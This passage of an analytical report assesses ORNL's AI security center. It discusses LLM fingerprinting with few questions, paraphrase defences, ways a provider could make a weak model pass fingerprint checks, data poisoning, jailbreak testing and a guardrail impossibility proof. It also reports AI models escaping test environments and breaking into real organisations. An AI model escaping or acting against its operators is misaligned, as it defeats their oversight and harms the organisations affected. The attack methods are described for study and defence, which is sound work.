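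Kurian and colleagues built on LLMmap, an earlier tool that asks a model eight hand-picked questions and passes the answers to a trained classifier to identify the model. They wanted to use fewer questions. With a language model's help, they wrote 50 candidate questions, then collected about 33,000 answers from nine small open models, varying settings such as how much randomness each model used. They then chose among the questions using reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a reward. The program picked questions one at a time and received a reward only after it had finished. The reward was higher for accurate identification and generally lower for long lists of questions, and the program settled on three questions.

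In the final test, those three questions identified the right model in 169 of 180 attempts (93.89 percent), compared with 148 (82.22 percent) for three random questions from the pool. Kurian and colleagues report this as a 14.2 percent improvement, which is relative; the absolute difference is 11.7 percentage points. One model, SmolLM2, accounts for 8 of the 21 extra successes. The random comparison appears to use only one of 19,600 possible sets of three questions, so it's unclear how much better the chosen three are than a typical set. In a separate test on the same nine models, LLMmap with its usual eight questions got 178 of 180 right. The main gain was therefore in needing fewer questions, which makes an attacker harder to spot.

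For the defence, a second language model rewrote each answer before it reached LLMmap. Kurian and colleagues tried seven versions of the instructions for this second model. The best version cut correct identifications from nearly 99 percent to 24.4 percent on average, with results for individual models ranging from 5 to 45 percent. The rewritten answers scored about 0.96 for similarity to the originals, where 1 means the same meaning. This suggests that the rewrites kept the general sense, but it is weaker evidence that they kept the details, because changing one number or dropping a "not" can make an answer wrong while barely affecting the score.

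The defence also seems to have been weaker against the three chosen questions. Kurian and colleagues report 5 to 15 misidentifications per model in that test, so 25 to 75 percent of identifications would have been correct if each model again had 20 attempts. They warn that someone who repeats the test many times may notice that one model comes up most often and guess that it is the real one.

All nine models were in the classifier's training data, and Kurian and colleagues did not vary the system prompt, the standing instructions that a company gives its chatbot. Later work suggests that both choices made identification easier. In *AdaptPrint*, Li, Zhang and Meng (2026) tested 27 models under 18 system prompts and found that fixed questions did poorly. Their method writes questions to suit the service's subject and compares the service's answers with those of candidate models. It identified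 the right model 80.6 percent of the time, 32.5 percentage points more than the earlier method they compared it with.

In *FLIPS*, Richardeau, Dashyan and colleagues (2026) tried the harder task of telling apart 237 configurations of 25 models. They asked each configuration for random sequences of two symbols, which language models produce with characteristic biases. Their method identified the exact configuration 77 percent of the time from 32 queries. A retrained LLMmap reached 33 percent at most, though it was originally designed to ignore differences between configurations. When a tenth of the configurations were new to the *FLIPS* system, it recognised only 41 percent of those as new, and it was wrong most of the times it labelled a configuration as new.

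Richardeau and colleagues assume that the service isn't trying to deceive anyone. When the host is trying to deceive, the evidence mostly favours the host. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) examined fingerprints meant to prove who owns a model, and found that a determined host could defeat most of them with little loss of quality. *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* (2026) describes how a provider could train a weak model to pass for a stronger one in fingerprint checks, including LLMmap's. However, the fingerprint in *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) survived when another model reworded the questions. ORNL's defence rewords the answers, so that result doesn't show whether the newer fingerprint would survive it.

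## How does CAISER present AI risk to government, and how well is that account supported?

ORNL named two partners when it launched CAISER: the Information Directorate of the Air Force Research Laboratory and the Science and Technology Directorate of the Department of Homeland Security. GovCIO Media & Research later also listed the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the military, as a partner. Nobody has published the size or terms of any contract with these partners, so it is unclear which of them are also sponsors. The known funding for the published work came from elsewhere. For example, ORNL's own research programme paid for Lantern, and an intelligence-community laboratory paid for the polyglot study.

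At the launch, ORNL said the center would research AI's weaknesses, develop ways to test AI products, write strategic reports, and educate policymakers and the public. In the April 2024 briefing, Sadovnik said that an agency hands over its algorithm and the center finds out how it performs under attack. GovCIO Media & Research's *Energy Lab Officials Highlight Importance of AI Security* covers a conference in Virginia where he told federal officials that the center also passes lessons from one agency to another. He advised agencies there to identify the risks, measure them, and then decide which to accept, because "sometimes risks are OK".

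The center's clearest public link to a specific military use is a partnership between ORNL and Vanderbilt University, announced in May 2024. According to FORNL (2024), a friends' group for the laboratory, the partnership would begin with the Air Force's autonomous vehicles, such as the X-62A VISTA, a test aircraft that AI can fly. The partners promised evidence that would help Air Force systems meet the Defense Department's rules for "continuous authorization to operate", under which a system must keep meeting requirements to stay approved. They also promised to give decision-makers the confidence to adopt AI rapidly. These two promises can conflict, because honest testing sometimes gives a reason to delay adoption.

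ORNL appears to have published few, if any, strategic reports on AI risk in energy infrastructure, nuclear nonproliferation, biometrics or autonomous vehicles. Its page about the center says staff evaluate AI used in international nuclear monitoring and test AI for drones and robots, but gives no findings. ORNL's *AI for national security* warns of "extreme threats" to the electrical grid and military systems without describing an attack or estimating its likelihood. It also says ORNL-led technology has made a "major difference" in Ukraine and Gaza, where AI assesses damage to buildings. It gives no figures for that claim, which concerns what AI can do, not how well it resists attack. The center may have written reports that only its sponsors can read, but those can't support its public claims.

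### Four sources of risk

Sadovnik instead gave the reporters a framework, tracing the risks of AI to four properties of deep neural networks: they depend on data, nobody fully understands them, they generate content, and they make decisions.

The first two explain most of the attacks that the center studies. Sadovnik illustrated opacity with face recognition. Someone writing a face-recognition program by hand might measure the distance between the eyes, and would then know which measurement to protect. A network may rely on details that no person would notice, so an attacker can change those details without visibly changing the face. Sadovnik said that opacity also lets unexpected biases develop.

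He was more cautious in his claims about generated content. It could include malware as well as misinformation, but he said scientists could not yet answer whether language models pose a real threat by helping people do harm. He asked how much worse machine-written propaganda was than the work of 100 hired writers. He thought computer scientists were not qualified to answer that, and wanted the center to bring in social scientists.

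The fourth property raises the problem of alignment and, at the extreme, the question of whether AI could end humanity. Begoli wanted researchers to "quantify the existential threat", with help from philosophy, psychology and neuroscience. The Washington Times (2024) reported that he feared a system so good at its task that it harms people along the way, and so widespread that nobody can remove it. Sadovnik said the center would not dismiss such risks, but that they were not its main focus or part of the main threat at the time. The center does not appear to have published an estimate of existential risk or a method for making one.

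Sadovnik's ranking was reasonable in April 2024 but is now out of date. In October 2026, Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds wrote to the White House about AI models that had escaped their test environments and broken into real companies, organisations and governments. According to *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (Johnson, 2026), hundreds of such incidents, and possibly tens of thousands, may have gone on for months before OpenAI's staff noticed. These incidents are far from the end of humanity, but they belong to Sadovnik's fourth category because the systems did things their operators had not wanted. Testing only whether an outsider can fool a model would miss this kind of failure.

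### Red teaming and certified data

Begoli prefers "AI vulnerability research" to "red teaming" because he thinks the center's approach goes well beyond what the popular term suggests. Sadovnik told the Defense Writers Group that much red teaming of language models consisted of hiring people to try to break them, and that the discipline was not very mature. He thought researchers could improve on it by looking inside a model to learn what it knows and by using algorithms to push other algorithms to their limits.

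A red team that breaks a system shows that it can fail, but vulnerability research should also explain why, so that developers can fix the cause and look for it elsewhere. The polyglot research meets that standard better than Photon does. Koch's team traced the failures to the step that identifies a file's format, whereas ORNL has described how fast Photon runs but not what it has found.

Begoli also warned against concentrating on language models because he expected a new architecture within a year or two. Language models still dominate in late 2026, so his prediction was early at best. But developers now run them as agents that can use other software, which has changed what testers need to examine.

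He proposed certifying training data at the source, at least for government and defence. He compared data to food, which people want checked before they eat it. He called this a belief, not a research result. The case for checking early is strong if he is right that poisoning is very hard to detect in a finished model.

It is less clear what the certifier should check. In their poisoning experiments, Souly and colleagues put 250 poisoned documents in the largest model's training data. If all the documents were about the same length, an inspector who read 10,000 of them at random would have had less than a 2 percent chance of seeing a poisoned one. An inspector who did see one might not recognise it as poisoned, as with the harmless, correctly labelled PDFs in Begoli's own example.

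Certification would therefore have to rely mainly on records of where the data came from and who could have changed it. Even a trustworthy source is not enough, because an attacker can buy a website's domain after its owner lets it expire. A certificate would be safer if it covered one fixed copy of the data, but developers would then need a new certificate whenever they added anything. That is a serious drawback for malware detectors, which, as Sadovnik pointed out, have to keep learning from new files.

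### The $20 deepfake

Begoli told the reporters that a deepfake, a realistic fake video made with AI, had cost $20 and taken two and a half hours to make. Sudarshan Srinivasan, a colleague at ORNL, had blended his own face into a YouTube video of one of Begoli's talks. The resulting figure looked a little like both men and spoke in Begoli's voice. Begoli later told ORNL that the deepfake had cost about the same amount but taken two hours. GovCIO Media & Research's *Energy Researchers Aim For Holistic Approach to AI Issues* put the cost at $10, but the transcript of the briefing has $20.

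Those figures describe something the team did, though the $20 presumably leaves out Srinivasan's salary. The cost of detection is Begoli's guess. He said "I suspect" that detection would take months and probably cost $100,000, since the best methods look for signs such as blood flow in the face. GovCIO left out the "I suspect" and reported the figure as "more than $100,000".

By these figures, detecting a deepfake costs 5,000 times as much as making one, but the two costs may not be comparable. The $20 paid for one video. The $100,000 sounds more like the cost of developing a detector, which could then check many videos. If it checked 10,000, the development cost would be $10 per video. In this case, anyone who found the original talk on YouTube could have exposed the fake in minutes, though many fakes have no public original. Begoli did not report showing the video to viewers or running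 it through a detector, so the demonstration shows only that deepfakes are cheap to make, and the claim that they are expensive to detect remains unsupported.

Whatever the ratio, he worried that a fake could do its damage before anyone analysed it, particularly among people who didn't know how good fakes had become. He mentioned a crude video from 2022 in which Ukraine's president appeared to tell his troops to give up. He said a teenager would have seen through it but a grandmother with a phone might not. He didn't think watermarks were good enough, and thought public education was perhaps the most effective defence.

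### Was nobody else looking?

Begoli told the reporters that the center was formed to address problems that "nobody is truly systematically looking at". Taken literally, this was false. The Washington Times pointed out that the National Security Agency (NSA) had set up its own AI Security Center in 2023, and that OpenAI and Anthropic were studying the dangers of AI. The British and American governments had each created an AI safety institute by then, and *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes research, most of it empirical, as one of the institutes' core functions. DARPA had partly funded the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, the library that supplies Lantern's attacks. ORNL itself had cited past research on poisoning and altered stop signs when it announced the center.

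Begoli softened the claim within the hour, saying he did not mean that the center was the only one interested. He also made a better argument, that cybersecurity has degrees, colleges and centers of excellence while AI security had nothing like them. Even with thousands of papers, a young field can lack people who check which published attacks work on the systems agencies use. That gap would justify the center even taking the NSA's work into account.

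Begoli argues that a national laboratory is useful because it sits between companies, universities and government. In his account, companies want their own products to work, universities concentrate on basic research, and a laboratory knows what its agencies need. He praised Anthropic's work but said the company focused narrowly on things that could hurt its profits. That criticism was too simple, because Anthropic's researchers helped with the Souly study, which examined poisoning in general rather than the safety of one company's product.

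The argument from independence is stronger. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centers to assess advanced AI. The agreements they work under restrict outside business, so the centers don't depend on money from the developers they would assess. The proposal names four candidates but not ORNL, although it is also a federally funded research center, under the Energy Department.

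CAISER is independent of AI developers, but it needs government agencies to pay for its risk assessments. Begoli said of AI companies that "the scary stuff about AI also makes AI sell better", and Sadovnik found it hard to tell whether the companies were truly worried or wanted their products to look exciting. CAISER could be suspected of a similar motive, though nobody seems to have made this criticism publicly, and its funding does not show that it has exaggerated anything. Sponsors may also create pressure to understate risks, because an agency that has already decided to deploy a system would prefer a good result. The best protection against both pressures is to publish methods and success rates, including failed attacks, but CAISER has done little of this for its own tools.

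### What can an assessment promise?

Suppose testers send a chatbot 60,000 jailbreak prompts, an hour's work at Photon's stated rate, and every one fails. If the attempts were independent, the testers could use a standard statistical rule to conclude with 95 percent confidence that the true success rate is below about 3 in 60,000, or 0.005 percent. An attacker who sent a million similar prompts might still succeed up to about 50 times. The estimate also applies only to similar prompts, and a capable attacker would look for a method that the testers had not tried.

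In June 2026, NIST announced a mathematical proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025) bases the argument on Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that any consistent set of rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable.

Vassilev models a guardrail as a checker, C, that takes a statement T and a proposed proof p and returns 1 if the proof is valid. Let x be a forbidden prompt, and let T be the statement "every program that outputs x is longer than n". An attacker can always make a new forbidden prompt by adding harmless words to an old one, so there are infinitely many forbidden prompts. Only finitely many programs have length n or less, so T must be true for some x.

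Now suppose the checker could verify T for one of these prompts. Someone could then write a program that runs through every prompt and every proof, and outputs the first x for which the checker accepts a proof of T. This program needs only about log₂ n bits to store n, plus a fixed amount of code, so for large n it is shorter than n. It would be a short program that outputs x, which T says cannot exist. The checker can therefore never verify T:

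C(T, p) ≠ 1 for every proof p.

This shows that no checker can verify certain facts about forbidden prompts. Vassilev concludes that some forbidden prompts will get past any guardrail, but that does not seem to follow. The unverifiable fact is about the length of programs, and a filter can block x without verifying it. A filter that refused every prompt would be useless, but it would block every attack. Vassilev's definition of alignment requires a system to answer acceptable prompts, but the proof never uses that requirement.

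The practical argument is stronger. Language is ambiguous, so a question about how people break the encryption that banks use could come from a historian, a student or a thief. Modern systems also accept prompts as long as a shelf of books, so nobody could test every possible prompt. Vassilev recommends that organisations keep searching for new attacks and updating their guardrails, and prepare to limit the damage when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make the next successful attack require more resources than attackers have.

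On this view, an assessment applies to one version of a system at one point in time. An agency can learn from it which attacks the testers tried, how many worked, and how much effort the first success took. The result becomes less reliable whenever the developer changes the model or someone invents a new attack. ORNL's Shaun Gleason made a similar point when he called AI security a continuous "cat and mouse game", according to ORNL. The center promises to "ensure AI can be trusted when it matters most", which no test can do.

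### Federal testing in 2026

Johnson describes the Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which is separate from CAISER, as the administration's main body for testing advanced AI. In May 2026, when it was still called CAISI, it reached agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in classified environments, according to Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026).

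President Trump added a second route when he signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The order directs national security agencies to build a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House settled the voluntary framework for these tests by early August.

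CAISER has no publicly documented role in any of this, though it could be doing classified work. The Department of Energy did list its parent laboratory, Oak Ridge, among ten national laboratories in the TRAINS Taskforce, which the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, chaired to coordinate national security testing. It is unclear whether the taskforce is still active. Cantwell and Rounds have proposed making the national laboratories and the Energy Department federal testing sites, where staff would check models for hacking skills, help with biological or chemical weapons, and attempts to escape. Johnson's account of the proposal does not mention CAISER.

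The Energy Department's AI programmes show a similar pattern. In April 2026 the department launched Mjölnir, a testbed for AI models that help run and plan the electrical grid, but its partner was Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, according to the Department of Energy's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026). ORNL's most prominent role is leading the American Science Cloud, part of the Genesis Mission, which aims to double the productivity of American science within a decade. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *ORNL researchers showcase AI-driven science at national expo* describes that work, along with AI for 3D printing and plant research, but doesn't mention CAISER.
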